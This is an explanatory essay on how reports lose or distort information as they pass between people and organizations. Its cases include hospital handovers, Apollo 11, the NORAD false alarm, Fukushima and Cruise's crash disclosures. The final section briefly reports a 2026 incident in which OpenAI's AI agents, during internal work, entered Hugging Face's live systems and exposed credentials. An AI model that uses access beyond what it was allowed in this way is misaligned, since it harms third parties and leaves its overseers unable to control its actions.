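Hospitals have tested a more thorough method. When doctors change shifts, the outgoing doctor tells the incoming one about each patient, often in whatever order comes to mind. I-PASS is a programme that gives this handover a fixed order, and its name stands for the parts:

- illness severity, which says how sick the patient is
- patient summary
- action list, which sets out what the next doctor has to do
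- situation awareness and contingency planning, meaning what might go wrong and what to do if it does
- synthesis by receiver, in which the incoming doctor restates the main points and asks questions

The last part is the kind of read-back that could have caught the NRC's mistake, because the receiver has to restate the meaning in their own words.

Starmer, Spector and colleagues tested the programme in nine North American children's hospitals and published the results in 2014 as *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*. They compared 10,740 admissions from before and after the programme began. Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after.

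The study had no comparison group of hospitals that carried on as before, so something else that changed over the same months could explain the improvement. That is less likely because harm that no doctor could have prevented hardly changed (3.0 against 2.8 per 100 admissions), and healthier patients or laxer record-keeping would probably have reduced it too. The fall in errors was statistically significant at only six of the nine hospitals.

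This study can't show which part of the programme worked, because the hospitals introduced the fixed order together with training, observation, feedback and a publicity campaign. Doctors who know someone is watching their handovers may take more care, whatever order they use.

Later evidence is encouraging but weaker on harm to patients. In a follow-up programme in 32 hospitals, doctors reported about 47% fewer harmful events linked to handovers. This was again a before-and-after comparison, and it relied on what doctors remembered and chose to report. In a trial by Parent and colleagues (2018), intensive care units switched at randomly assigned times to a version of the method designed for them. Clinicians felt better prepared after these handovers, but the trial did not detect a change in outcomes such as the length of patients' stays.

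Relaying information is also easier at a shift change than on an emergency call. A shift change happens at a known hour, usually between people with the same training who can both consult the patient's notes. A fixed order should still help strangers on a bad phone line, because it makes a missing part easy to notice, as it did with the emergency call takers' list.

### The Apollo 11 alarm

A relay can avoid the problem of missing context if both ends have agreed in advance what a message means. On 20 July 1969, Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin were descending to the Moon when their computer signalled an alarm. Neither astronaut knew what the code, 1202, meant, and Armstrong radioed it to Mission Control in Houston and asked for a reading on it. Within about half a minute of the alarm, Houston told them they could continue.

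The code meant that the computer had more jobs waiting than its memory could hold. Its programmers had prepared for this, so the computer restarted itself, dropped the less important jobs and carried on steering. The landing could therefore go ahead as long as the alarm did not become continuous and the navigation still looked good.

Houston could answer so quickly because it had mishandled a similar alarm in a simulation that month. The guidance officer, Steve Bales, had called off the landing unnecessarily, so the flight director, Gene Kranz, told the team to work out the correct response to every alarm of this type. Jack Garman, a computer specialist who supported Bales from another room, wrote the answers out by hand. When Armstrong read out the real code, Garman recognised it and told Bales. Bales gave his approval, and the astronaut Charlie Duke radioed the approval to the crew.

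Armstrong passed on the four digits without interpreting them. If he had reported that the computer was overloaded or failing, Houston would have had to guess which of its many faults he meant. The digits let him describe precisely a problem he did not understand, and they let Garman use an answer he had worked out earlier, when he was not under pressure.

Several conditions made this easier than the relay from Three Mile Island. The crew were passing on a code, which needs no unit, and it came from the only computer steering the lander, so they didn't have to say where. The alarm had just sounded, so they hardly needed to give a time. Houston was also receiving data directly from the spacecraft, so Bales could check that the navigation was working without relying on the crew's description. A radiation reading has none of these advantages. The same reading of 1,200 can be alarming in one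 place and harmless to the public in another.

A code is also useless if the receiver does not have the list, or if nobody foresaw the problem. It can be easier to distort than ordinary speech, because one misheard digit may turn it into another valid code. Later in the descent the computer produced a 1201 alarm, which happened to require the same response as the earlier alarm. Another pair of neighbouring codes might require opposite responses.

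One protection is a *check digit*, an extra digit calculated from the others. The digits of 1202 add up to 5, so a system could display the code as 1202-5. A listener who wrote down 1302-5 could see that the digits add up to 6 and ask again. This simple version catches any single wrong digit but not two swapped digits, since 1220 also adds up to 5. Few people would do the sum in an emergency, so the method suits codes that the receiver types into a computer, which can check the sum.

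Agreed vocabularies apply the same idea to words. Denmark and Sweden adopted a restricted list of 150 terms for the railway between them, where staff speak different languages, along with rules for saying numbers digit by digit and repeating messages. Chase and colleagues describe this as a safeguard but give no figures for its effect on errors. A short list is easy to learn and hard to misunderstand, but it leaves people without words for an event its writers did not foresee, so they need permission to fall back on ordinary speech.

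### A model message

Radiation readings, tank pressures and water levels are too varied for a list of codes, but a caller can still give every reading in the same form. This one has six parts, filled in for the helicopter reading and for the invented Tank 4:

| Part | Three Mile Island | Tank 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 1,200 | 8.2 |
| Unit | Millirems per hour | Bar |
| Place | In the air, 130 feet above the Unit 2 vent stack | Tank 4 |
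| Time | 8:01 a.m. | 14:00 |
| Instrument | Radiation meter in a helicopter | Pressure gauge, averaged over five minutes |
| Confidence | Two readings, five minutes apart; says nothing direct about the level on the ground | About 0.2 too low while the pressure is rising |

When a reading is changing, the caller should also give an earlier reading and its time. For Tank 4, that is 6 bar at 13:30. The emergency director can then work out that the pressure has risen by 2.2 bar in 30 minutes and will reach the 10-bar limit just before 14:25. Correcting for the 0.2 bar gives a rise of 2.4 bar and moves the deadline to 14:20, when the valve actually opens, and a crew on the road beside the tank could need those five minutes.

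The part about confidence should say what could be wrong, because "fairly sure" gives the listener nothing to check. If the caller does not know one of the parts, they should say so, for example with "place unknown", instead of skipping it. The person at NRC headquarters who announced the 1,200 reading may not have known where it came from. Saying that would have prompted someone to ask the plant.

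If Cardosi's results for pilots apply here, most people can't reliably take in six parts at once. The caller can give the value, unit and place first, then the rest after the listener has read those back. A listener with a printed form can write down each part as it arrives and ask for any part whose box is still empty.

The whole message takes less than half a minute to say, or perhaps a minute with read-back. That is a small delay for a decision about evacuating everyone within 10 miles, but too long for a warning to leave a building. A one-word order is better there, and the details can follow once people are moving. No trial has tested this exact format in an emergency, and it cannot correct a gauge that is wrong. The NRC later set up a data link that sends readings from nuclear plants straight to its staff, but a reading on a screen in Washington needs the same six parts.

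## How errors build up over several relays

The six-part message suits a single phone call, but a reading may pass through four or five people before it reaches someone who can order an evacuation. Each person can drop or change part of it, and the later ones cannot tell what the earlier ones left out.

### What a relay cannot add

Information theory, the mathematics of communication, limits what a relay can contribute. Suppose the supervisor at the plant knows nothing about the state of Tank 4 except what the assistant said on the phone. Then nothing the supervisor writes can carry more information about the tank than the assistant's call did. This is the *data-processing inequality*. If X is the event, Y is the message a relay receives and Z is the message the relay sends on, then:

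I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

I stands for *mutual information*, which is how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, measured in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question provides one bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand. The two sides are equal only if Z keeps all the information Y has about the event, as it does when someone copies a message word for word.

In the Tank 4 chain, the assistant left out the operator's remark that the pressure was "up from six", so neither the supervisor nor the director could have recovered the trend from "about eight" alone. They needed another source of information about the tank, such as a call to the operator. The inequality does not apply to a relay who has such a source, because Z then depends on more than Y.

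A relay can make a message more useful even though it can't add information about the event. For example, a supervisor who uses two pressure readings to estimate when the valve will open saves the director a calculation. A language model that rewrites another model's summary also can't add information about the event.

### A yes-or-no message over several hops

The simplest chain carries one yes or no, such as whether a valve is open. Suppose that at each hop the answer flips with probability p, whichever answer it was and whatever happened at earlier hops. After n hops, the probability that the answer is wrong is:

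(1 − (1 − 2p)ⁿ) / 2

Let p be the chance that a hop flips the answer, and e the chance that the answer is wrong before the hop. The answer is wrong after the hop if it was wrong and did not flip, which has probability e(1 − p), or if it was right and flipped, which has probability (1 − e)p. These add up to p + (1 − 2p)e. The chance of being right minus the chance of being wrong was 1 − 2e before the hop and is (1 − 2p)(1 − 2e) after it, so each hop multiplies this difference by 1 − 2p. The difference starts at 1, so after n hops it is (1 − 2p)ⁿ, and the chance that the answer is wrong is (1 − (1 − 2p)ⁿ)/2.

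With p = 0.05, the results are:

| Hops | Chance that the answer is wrong | Information left, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.71 |
| 2 | 9.5% | 0.55 |
| 5 | 20.5% | 0.27 |
| 10 | 32.6% | 0.09 |
| 20 | 43.9% | 0.01 |

The last column assumes that yes and no were equally likely at the start. At least one flip happens in 22.6% of five-hop chains, but in about 2% of all five-hop chains the flips cancel out and the final answer is still right.

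The error rate never rises above 50%, but *On the Capacity of the Binary-Symmetric Parallel-Relay Network* (2012) notes that a link with a flip probability of 50% transfers no information. A relay who was always wrong would be more useful, because the listener could reverse every answer.

Engineers can slow this decay by sending the message more than once. *Simple Coding Techniques for Many-Hop Relaying* (2021) studies how long the final receiver in a chain like this one must wait for its error rate to fall to one in three or less when every relay keeps sending. The aim is to find methods whose waiting time grows only in proportion to the number of relays.

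Where people compare the copies also matters. Suppose each of five hops carries three copies of the message. If the relays forward every copy separately and only the last person takes the majority answer, the error rate falls from 20.5% to 10.9%. If every relay takes the majority before passing the answer on, it falls to 3.5% for the same number of transmissions. Comparing copies at each hop, like using read-back on every call, catches many errors before they reach the next person. Neither method helps if the first person misread the gauge.

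### Chains of people

People relaying a message often shorten it, rearrange it or adjust it to fit what they already believe. They rarely turn a yes into a no. In his 1932 book *Remembering*, the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett described how a Native American story gradually changed to fit British participants' own culture as they passed it from one to the next.

*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) applied Bartlett's method to messages about danger. The researchers ran 15 chains and analysed up to ten people in each. The first person spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical whose safety is disputed, and then discussed it with the second person, who discussed it with the third, and so on. The researchers transcribed every conversation and tracked 61 separate pieces of information.

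In one chain presented as typical, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the next position and three reached the end, all of them distorted. People along the chain introduced seven new pieces, two of which survived to the end. Across all the chains, the chance of losing a given piece was highest at the first two positions and then settled at about 20% per relay, so a constant rate would describe the early losses poorly.

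The messages in different chains also became less alike with each relay. At the first position, an average of 53% of the information in one chain's message was missing from another's. By the tenth, the average was 87%. Two officials at the ends of different chains could easily think they were hearing about different events.

Warnings survived better than reassurance. On the study's fitted curves, the tenth person made about 24% as many negative statements about triclosan as the first, but only 11% as many positive ones. Participants who thought the chemical more dangerous tended to pass on a more alarming message, although that link was weak (a correlation of 0.25). The messages also changed the listeners' opinions. Moussaïd and colleagues describe the change with a simple equation:

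new concern = old concern + 0.45 × (share of negative statements − old concern)

Concern runs from 0 to 1, and the share is the number of negative statements divided by the total number of positive and negative statements. If someone with a concern of 0.4 hears a message in which 80% of those statements are negative, their concern rises to 0.58. Their new opinion then influences the message they pass on. In the researchers' computer simulations, this feedback could make a group's existing leaning more extreme even when the original message was balanced.

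If relays in the yes-or-no model make one kind of error more often than the other, this bias can come to outweigh the event. Suppose they turn "safe" into "danger" 10% of the time but "danger" into "safe" only 2% of the time. After five hops, 39% of the messages that began as "safe" say "danger". In a very long chain, 83% of messages say "danger" whatever happened, because the share depends only on the relays' error rates (10 / (10 + 2) = 0.83).

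Relaying can also bias reports towards reassurance. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* describes an experiment in which people in a network could send danger or safe signals to their neighbours. The first time a simulated disaster struck, false "safe" signals spread further than true warnings. The warnings spread further in later rounds, but a new kind of emergency is more like the first round.

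Stress is also linked to both weaker and stronger alarm. In *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* (Popovic, Bentele and colleagues, 2020), half of the participants had to speak and do mental arithmetic in front of an audience before reading articles about the chemical triclosan. Reading the articles raised this group's concern by 11 points out of 100, compared with 23 for the others, and the stressed group wrote less negative messages. But participants who *felt* more stressed were more concerned and wrote more alarming messages. The experiment covered only one relay, and the stress came from a task unrelated to the chemical, so the results are a poor guide to how someone beside a leaking tank would report the leak.

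All these participants were volunteers with no duty to get the details right, and a tank's pressure is less open to opinion than a chemical's safety, so trained operators should lose less information. Even so, the message about Tank 4 ended much like the triclosan messages, with a judgement ("stable") that remained after the facts had dropped out.

### Memory, notes and a printed sheet

Nurses pass on information that is closer to an instrument reading, and they do it at every change of shift. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Patient Safety and Quality* (2008), a US government handbook, describes an experiment that Pothier and colleagues published in 2005. They simulated five consecutive handovers of 12 fictional patients in three ways:

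| Method | Information kept over the five handovers |
|---|---|
| Speech alone | 0–26% |
| Speech, with the receiver taking notes | 31–58% |
| Speech, with a printed sheet of patient details | 96–100% |

When nurses relied on speech alone, no information survived in two of the five rounds, and this was the only method that introduced false information. This was a single small simulation with fictional patients, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a ward. But the gap between the methods is very large, because each person who relies on memory or notes works from the previous person's version, whereas a printed sheet gives the fifth nurse the same details as the first.

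A sheet also passes on any mistakes written on it, so its readers can all agree on a dose that is wrong. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality cites another study that found errors in 67% of the sheets doctors used at handover, including missing allergies and wrong medication.

Many reports are never written down. *Always Connect*, an account by Toronto's Sunnybrook hospital of its own research, describes 141 cases in which trainee doctors had covered the night shift. The trainees left out 40% of the clinically important issues at the morning handover and failed to document 86% of them in the patient's record. If three people in a row each left out 40% of what they had heard, only about 22% of the original information would remain.

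Receivers can recover some of the missing information by asking questions, which the mathematical model does not allow. In one of the handbook's examples, an incoming nurse asks why a patient's chart shows no pain relief, and the outgoing nurse realises that she gave morphine without recording it. *Nursing handovers as resilient points of care* (Drach-Zahavy and Hadid, 2015) examined 200 real handovers and found fewer treatment errors in the next shift when nurses met face to face and the incoming team asked questions. Nurses who ask more questions may also be more careful in other ways, which could explain part of the difference.

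### Uncertainty absorption

People in organizations often deliberately leave out the evidence because their superiors want a conclusion. James March and Herbert Simon named this *uncertainty absorption* in their 1958 book *Organizations*. The receiver must then judge the conclusion mostly by how far they trust the sender, so people can treat a weak clue as fact within two relays.

A gas detector at the chemical plant checks the air regularly. It sounds an alarm on 99% of checks made during a leak and on 1% of checks made when there is no leak. One check in 1,000 takes place during a leak.

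Of 100,000 checks, 100 involve a leak, and the detector sounds on 99 of them. It also sounds on 999 of the other 99,900. So when the alarm goes off, the chance of a real leak is 99 in 1,098, or about 9%. The detector is good, but leaks are so rare that false alarms outnumber true ones by ten to one.

The operator tells the supervisor that the gas alarm has gone off, and the supervisor tells the director that there is a gas leak. Anyone who knew the detector's record could work out the 9% chance of a leak from the operator's statement, but not from the supervisor's. The supervisor's statement will be wrong ten times out of eleven. The supervisor may still be right to want people moved, since a 9% chance of toxic gas is a serious risk. But the director has to weigh that risk against the dangers of evacuation, and cannot do so while believing the leak is certain.

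### The same alarm counted twice

Missing evidence does more damage when a report travels by two routes. Suppose the operator tells both the supervisor and the safety officer about the alarm, each of them rings the director, and the director assumes that two separate detectors have sounded. Two independent detectors would both sound on about 98 of the 100 checks with a leak (99% of 99%), and on about 10 of the 99,900 without one (1% of 1%). On that assumption, the chance of a leak would be 98 in 108, or 91%.

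The true figure is still 9%, because only one detector sounded. The director's second caller has seen nothing that the first had not, unlike the independent neighbours in the FirstEnergy example.

Real sources often fall between fully independent and identical. Suppose two detectors share some wiring, so that 10% of one detector's false alarms also set off the other. Both would then sound on about 109 of the checks without a leak instead of 10, and the chance of a leak after two alarms would fall from 91% to 47%. Even modest sharing removes much of the value of a second report, and a director who hears only "there is a gas leak" from both callers cannot tell how independent the two reports are.

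### The NORAD false alarm of 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, showed a huge Soviet nuclear strike on the United States. UPI (2019) reports that alarms sounded at several American defence sites. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the same information appeared at the same time at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, and at the military command centre in the Pentagon.

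Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that the warning did not seem to be a local glitch because it was showing up in more than one place. If three screens fed by one computer agree, all three are probably working. But a fault in the computer would put the same false attack on every screen, so their agreement is not evidence that the computer is right.

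The false warning began at NORAD, which was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack. The simulation got into the live warning display. Reporters heard that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive calls that a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

The evidence against an attack came from separate U.S. radars and satellites, which watched for missiles directly and showed no launches. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* states that the test data ran for three minutes and that NORAD became confident there was no attack eight minutes after the data first appeared. In the meantime, ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not on board.

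Robert Gates, a White House aide at the time and later defense secretary, recounted how the warning reached Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, called and woke him to say that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski asked for confirmation, and Odom called back to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call President Carter, Odom called a third time to say the other warning systems showed nothing. Gates put the president's decision time at three to seven minutes, less than the eight NORAD needed.

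NORAD officers later told Senator Gary Hart that almost from the start they had seen "a very high probability" that the warning was false. If so, the calls to Brzezinski are a clear case of uncertainty absorption, because in Gates's version the first two contain no sign of that doubt. But the officers had a motive to stress how soon they had doubts, because they were explaining why nobody had told the president. Gates was also a relay, repeating years later what Brzezinski had told him. His story may mix two incidents, since its rising numbers resemble a false alarm in June 1980, when a NORAD computer reported 2 missiles and then 200.

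Separate instruments can also mislead if they detect something unrelated. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his work, the political scientist Scott Sagan pointed out that a Soviet missile test at the same moment could have made the outcome more dangerous. A satellite would have detected a real launch, and officers who already had an attack on their screens could easily have taken it as confirmation.

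### Provenance

Neither the director with two phone calls nor the officers with three screens had a record of each report's *provenance*, meaning where and when it originated and who had passed it on. For the gas alarm, this record could be one line: "Detector 7, sounded once at 14:02, heard from the control-room operator." If both callers give the same detector and time, the director knows to count one alarm.

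Provenance also lets the receiver skip most of the chain. If each relay has a 5% error rate, an answer passed through five people is wrong 20.5% of the time, but a director who can ring the first of them reduces that to 5%. The director has to know whom to ring, which can be difficult. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality cites a study in which only 23% of doctors could correctly name the main nurse looking after their patient, and 42% of nurses could name the doctor. If everyone knows whom to ring, the operator may get ten calls at once during an emergency.

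An easier method is to send the original along with the summary. In *NORAD False Alarm*, a White House memo written 12 days after the alarm, Odom (1979) put a very brief summary on top of the defense secretary's explanation of what had gone wrong. Odom recommended that the president also have a chance to read the longer version, "if only for the record". The printed sheet in the nursing experiment worked for the same reason, since each receiver could check the original details instead of relying on the last speaker. A person with three minutes to decide will probably read only the summary, so it should at least give the source and the main doubt.

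People relaying a message can drop or garble its source, just as they can any other part. An assistant who forgets "up from six" will probably forget "detector 7" as well. A form with a fixed place for the source helps. So does an identifying number that the machine attaches to each alarm, because people can copy a number without understanding it.

Two reports with different labels can also come from the same source. In 1979, the screens at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon were in different places under different commanders, so a label that gave only the location would have made them look independent. The receiver also needs a map of which systems feed which, and engineers have to draw it before the emergency and update it whenever they change a connection.

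Tracing a report to its source does not show that the source was right. In 1960, an American early-warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon, which were reported as a missile attack. A perfect record of the report's origin would have led back to a radar that had detected a real signal. Only a different kind of evidence, or someone who knew the Moon's position, could have shown that the interpretation was wrong.

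In the November 1979 false alarm, the most useful label would have been "test", displayed with every simulated missile wherever the data went. Running tests on a separate computer is safer still, because a label can be lost. NORAD had asked for a separate computer before the false alarm, but the request was turned down for lack of funds. Its commander, General James Hartinger, wrote in March 1980 that strict safeguards were in place to prevent a repeat and that a separate test facility was still to come.

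Three more false alarms followed in May and June. The Pentagon blamed the two in June on a faulty 46-cent chip and a badly designed message. NORAD's computer regularly sent the other command posts a message that "000" missiles had been launched, and the fault changed some of the zeros to twos. A "test" label would not have helped because no test data was involved, and a record of the message's source would have correctly named NORAD's computer. Officers called off the alert after checking the warning sensors and finding nothing unusual.

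## Reports passing up a hierarchy and between organizations

The officers who called off those alerts could check the warning sensors directly. Many people who receive a report cannot check it, and depend on someone from another rank or organization to tell them what happened. That person may fear blame, have a reputation to protect, or send the report to an inbox nobody is watching.

### Bad news and rank

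People are reluctant to deliver bad news even when they aren't to blame for it. In an experiment that the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser published in 1970, participants learned that another person should phone home because of either good or bad news. They passed on the good news more readily and more fully. Many of those with bad news told the person to call home but didn't say that the news was bad. Rosen and Tesser named this the MUM effect, for keeping "mum about undesirable messages".

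Those participants had nothing to lose, but an employee who reports a fault to a manager may be blamed for it. In 1978 the organizational researcher Charles O'Reilly reported laboratory and workplace research in which people passed favourable information to their superiors and withheld unfavourable information, even when it was important. They withheld more when they did not trust the superior. Uncertainty absorption, by contrast, can remove the evidence for both good and bad conclusions.

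Small losses at each level add up. Suppose that each of four levels in an organization passes on a serious problem 80% of the time. Only 41% of problems (0.8⁴) then reach the director. If there is a serious problem in one week out of ten, a director who hears nothing that week should still put the chance of one at about 6%. With only one level, the chance would be about 2%. The true chance may be higher than 6%, because the levels are not independent. If one senior manager is known for punishing bad news, everybody below may keep quiet.

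A missing report does not prove that anyone hid it. In an *honest delay*, people do not yet know the fact or are still checking it. In *poor routing*, they send the report to someone who cannot act on it or to a place where nobody looks. In *selective telling*, they leave out a fact that they know matters to the receiver. Better monitoring can shorten an honest delay and a named contact can fix poor routing, but neither does much about selective telling, which calls for penalties or for giving the receiver direct access to the evidence. To tell the three apart, an investigator has to establish who knew what and when.

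### The isolation condenser at Fukushima

Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi had an emergency cooler called an isolation condenser. Steam from the reactor flows through pipes in a tank of water, condenses and runs back down into the reactor. The condenser needs no pumps, but its valves have to be open. On 11 March 2011, the operators had been opening and closing one valve to stop the reactor from cooling too quickly, and it was closed when the tsunami cut off the power.

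The control room and the site emergency centre, in another building, then formed different beliefs about the condenser:

| Time | Control room | Site emergency centre |
|---|---|---|
| About 15:37 | The valve lights go out, so the crew cannot tell whether the condenser is working | Managers believe it is working |
| 18:18 | Some lights return and show closed valves; the crew open them and see steam | Managers still believe it is working |
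| 18:25 | The steam stops; the crew fear that the tank is empty and close a valve | Managers do not learn that the valve is closed |
| 21:30 | The crew reopen the valve | A restored gauge shows water above the fuel, which supports the managers' belief |
| About 23:50 | Workers get a very high pressure reading from the containment vessel | The site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, starts to suspect that the condenser has failed |

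The Japanese government's investigation committee criticised the crew for not making their doubts clear and the managers for not asking enough questions. Nobody had an obvious motive to hide the valve's position, so this looks like a failure to communicate rather than selective reporting. The managers were dealing with several reactors at once and had little besides telephone lines to the control rooms. Nobody on shift had used the condenser in a real emergency before, which made it harder to judge whether the steam they saw was enough.

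The false belief made other ways of cooling Unit 1 seem less urgent. Correcting it at 18:25 might not have saved the reactor, because fuel damage began before 19:00, according to TEPCO's later analysis. But it would have given the managers more than five extra hours to prepare for a meltdown.

A whiteboard in the emergency centre could have helped if it had shown when and how someone last confirmed each entry. At 20:00, a reader would be more likely to question "condenser running, steam seen at 18:18" than "condenser running". People who report opening a valve also need to report closing it, since the receiver will otherwise assume it is still open.

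### What Cruise knew about the dragging

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a company that General Motors (GM) mostly owned. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then it pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise later explained that the car's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to clear the lane instead of making an emergency stop. A second wrong diagnosis probably spared the woman further injury. According to Luu, who published detailed notes on the investigation, the car could have gone on for up to 100 feet. It stopped sooner because one wheel was spinning on her leg, and the software mistook the resulting difference in wheel speeds for a failed wheel-speed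 sensor.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what Cruise told regulators, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The firm collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors. The main regulators were NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issued permits for driverless cars.

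| Time | Event | Who knew about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| 2 October, 9:32 p.m. | The car sends a 14-second video that leaves out the dragging | No one at headquarters, as far as the investigators could establish |
| After 10 p.m. | A contractor at the scene photographs a trail of blood | The contractor, at least in part |
| 3 October, 12:53 a.m. | Cruise issues a statement that blames the Nissan | No change |
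| 2:14 a.m. | A 45-second video that shows the dragging is ready, but no one gets a notification | No change |
| 3:45 a.m. | Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, posts that the car moved again | Up to 77 people in a chat channel |
| 6:00 and 6:45 a.m. | The crisis team and senior leaders meet | More than 100 employees |
| 10:30 a.m. | Cruise briefs NHTSA | Cruise staff, but not the regulators |
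| 11:30 a.m. | Cruise briefs the DMV | Cruise staff, but apparently not the regulators |
| 1:40 p.m. | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video | NHTSA, once its staff watch it |
| 3:30 p.m. | City transport, police and fire officials see the full video | Those officials |
| 13 October | Cruise uploads the full video to the DMV | The DMV |
| 24 October | The DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits | The public, after press reports from 6 October |

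Most of the delay before 3:45 a.m. seems to have had innocent causes. The car had marked the full video as high priority, so Cruise's computers processed it early. But they notified staff only after processing the rest of the car's data, more than four hours later. The contractor was told to bring the phone with the photographs to Cruise's offices instead of posting them in the usual channel, apparently to protect the woman's privacy. Some of the remote staff in Arizona may also have known more. One told a colleague more than a week later about hearing bumps, and another had seen the car pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either.

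By the time of the briefings, Cruise's team knew about the car's second movement. At a meeting to prepare for the NHTSA briefing, Cruise's deputy general counsel called it the "biggest issue candidly". The team planned to play the full video and wait for questions, and wrote an answer in case the regulators asked why the car had moved.

Wood shared the video from his home computer, but his internet connection kept failing, and the picture froze or went blank. At least two people recalled that he also paused it after the first impact to answer questions and never restarted it. NHTSA's staff did not ask why the car had moved again, because they had not seen it move. Someone later marked the prepared answer to that question "[Not discussed]".

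Waiting for questions works only if the receiver can tell that something is missing, as the emergency call takers could from their list. NHTSA had something close to such a list, because it had asked in advance about the car's movements after the impact, but nobody went back through it at the end to check that Cruise had answered.

The 3:30 p.m. briefing shows how much the connection mattered. Cruise again said nothing about the dragging beforehand, but the video played properly. A fire official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved, and the officials watched the video again, perhaps half a dozen times in all. Two of the four Cruise employees present were also seeing it for the first time, and the second movement shocked them. The comparison is imperfect because the fire department had freed the woman from under the car, and its officials may have been paying closer attention to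 where it stopped.

### Was it deliberate?

The DMV maintains that the video it saw on 3 October ended at the first stop. Most of the Cruise employees at that meeting remembered the full version being played, but one agreed with the DMV. An examination of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played or tried to play the full video. The firm considered the dispute irrelevant because Cruise should have described the dragging to the regulators in words.

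The firm concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. Cruise sent the full video to NHTSA within hours and showed it to city officials, so hiding it from the DMV would have made little sense. But some staff knew that the regulators had missed the dragging. After the DMV meeting, the deputy general counsel wrote to a colleague that her "bigger concern" was that no regulator had realised that the car moved after running over the woman. Others later described colleagues as relieved that the DMV had not noticed. Nobody rang the regulators to correct their understanding. The video failed to play by accident, but staying silent after learning of the failure was much closer to selective telling.

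The evidence of selective telling is stronger in Cruise's dealings with the press. Its communications staff had told reporters that the car stopped immediately after hitting the woman, which they believed at first. At the 6:45 a.m. meeting, senior leaders discussed correcting the company's public statement and decided against it, partly because they thought editing it would damage their credibility. Staff kept giving reporters the false account well into the afternoon and showing them a video that ended at the impact. They stopped giving that account on 13 October, after a lawyer objected.

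Quinn Emanuel may have seen events from the company's side, since its clients were Cruise and GM and it did not interview any regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the firm quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but reports nothing about GM's. The firm's conclusion about intent also looks weaker since November 2024, when Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

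### A hundred people and nobody in charge

More than 100 people could know a fact without passing it on because each person in a large group can assume that someone else has done it, and the people who know may not be the ones who talk to outsiders. Cruise's chief legal officer told the investigators that he had sat through the DMV meeting without knowing about the dragging. The vice-president of government affairs said she first noticed the second movement while showing the video to the San Francisco mayor's transport adviser that morning. She did not ask colleagues about it because she had other calls to join. Quinn Emanuel found that no single person or team had taken responsibility for telling regulators everything.

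The company's written reports went wrong in a similar way. NHTSA requires a report within a day of a serious crash, with updates after 10 and 30 days, and asks for a description of what happened after the crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging wrote the one-day report. The deputy general counsel, who did know, had to approve it, but the company sent it without mentioning the dragging.

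For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there were "any updates to this incident" and any news of the pedestrian. One colleague replied "Unfortunately no". He later said he had meant only her medical condition, but the paralegal took it as an answer to both questions. The paralegal also checked the incident database, found nothing marked as an update and told NHTSA that there was nothing new. Asking the two questions separately could have prevented the mix-up. After GM urged Cruise to be more thorough, Cruise finally mentioned in the 30-day report that the car had pulled the pedestrian forward.

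### Two investigations of one attack

Cruise's staff had a fact that the regulators lacked. In July 2026, by contrast, evidence about a cyberattack was split between Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Neither company realised that the other's evidence concerned the same event. OpenAI's AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, had made the attack during internal work.

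The dates in this table come from Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*:

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | The agents enter its live systems | Does not know that its agents are responsible |
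| 13 July | Cuts off the agents' access | No change |
| 16 July | Announces an attack by an AI agent of unknown origin | Contacts Hugging Face to ask if the attack has affected it |
| 19 July | Still does not know who was responsible | Identifies an attack on its own systems and starts cancelling exposed passwords and keys |
| 20 July | Replies that it has already cancelled its own | Asks for help cancelling Hugging Face credentials and realises that the two incidents are one |
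| 21 July | Says it believes OpenAI had no malicious intent | Announces that its models were responsible |

The companies were in contact on 16 July, four days before they realized they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI was asking as a possible victim, so neither side had a reason to compare the attacker's traces with OpenAI's own records. They made the connection when both had the same list of stolen credentials, which served the same purpose as the detector number in the gas-alarm example.

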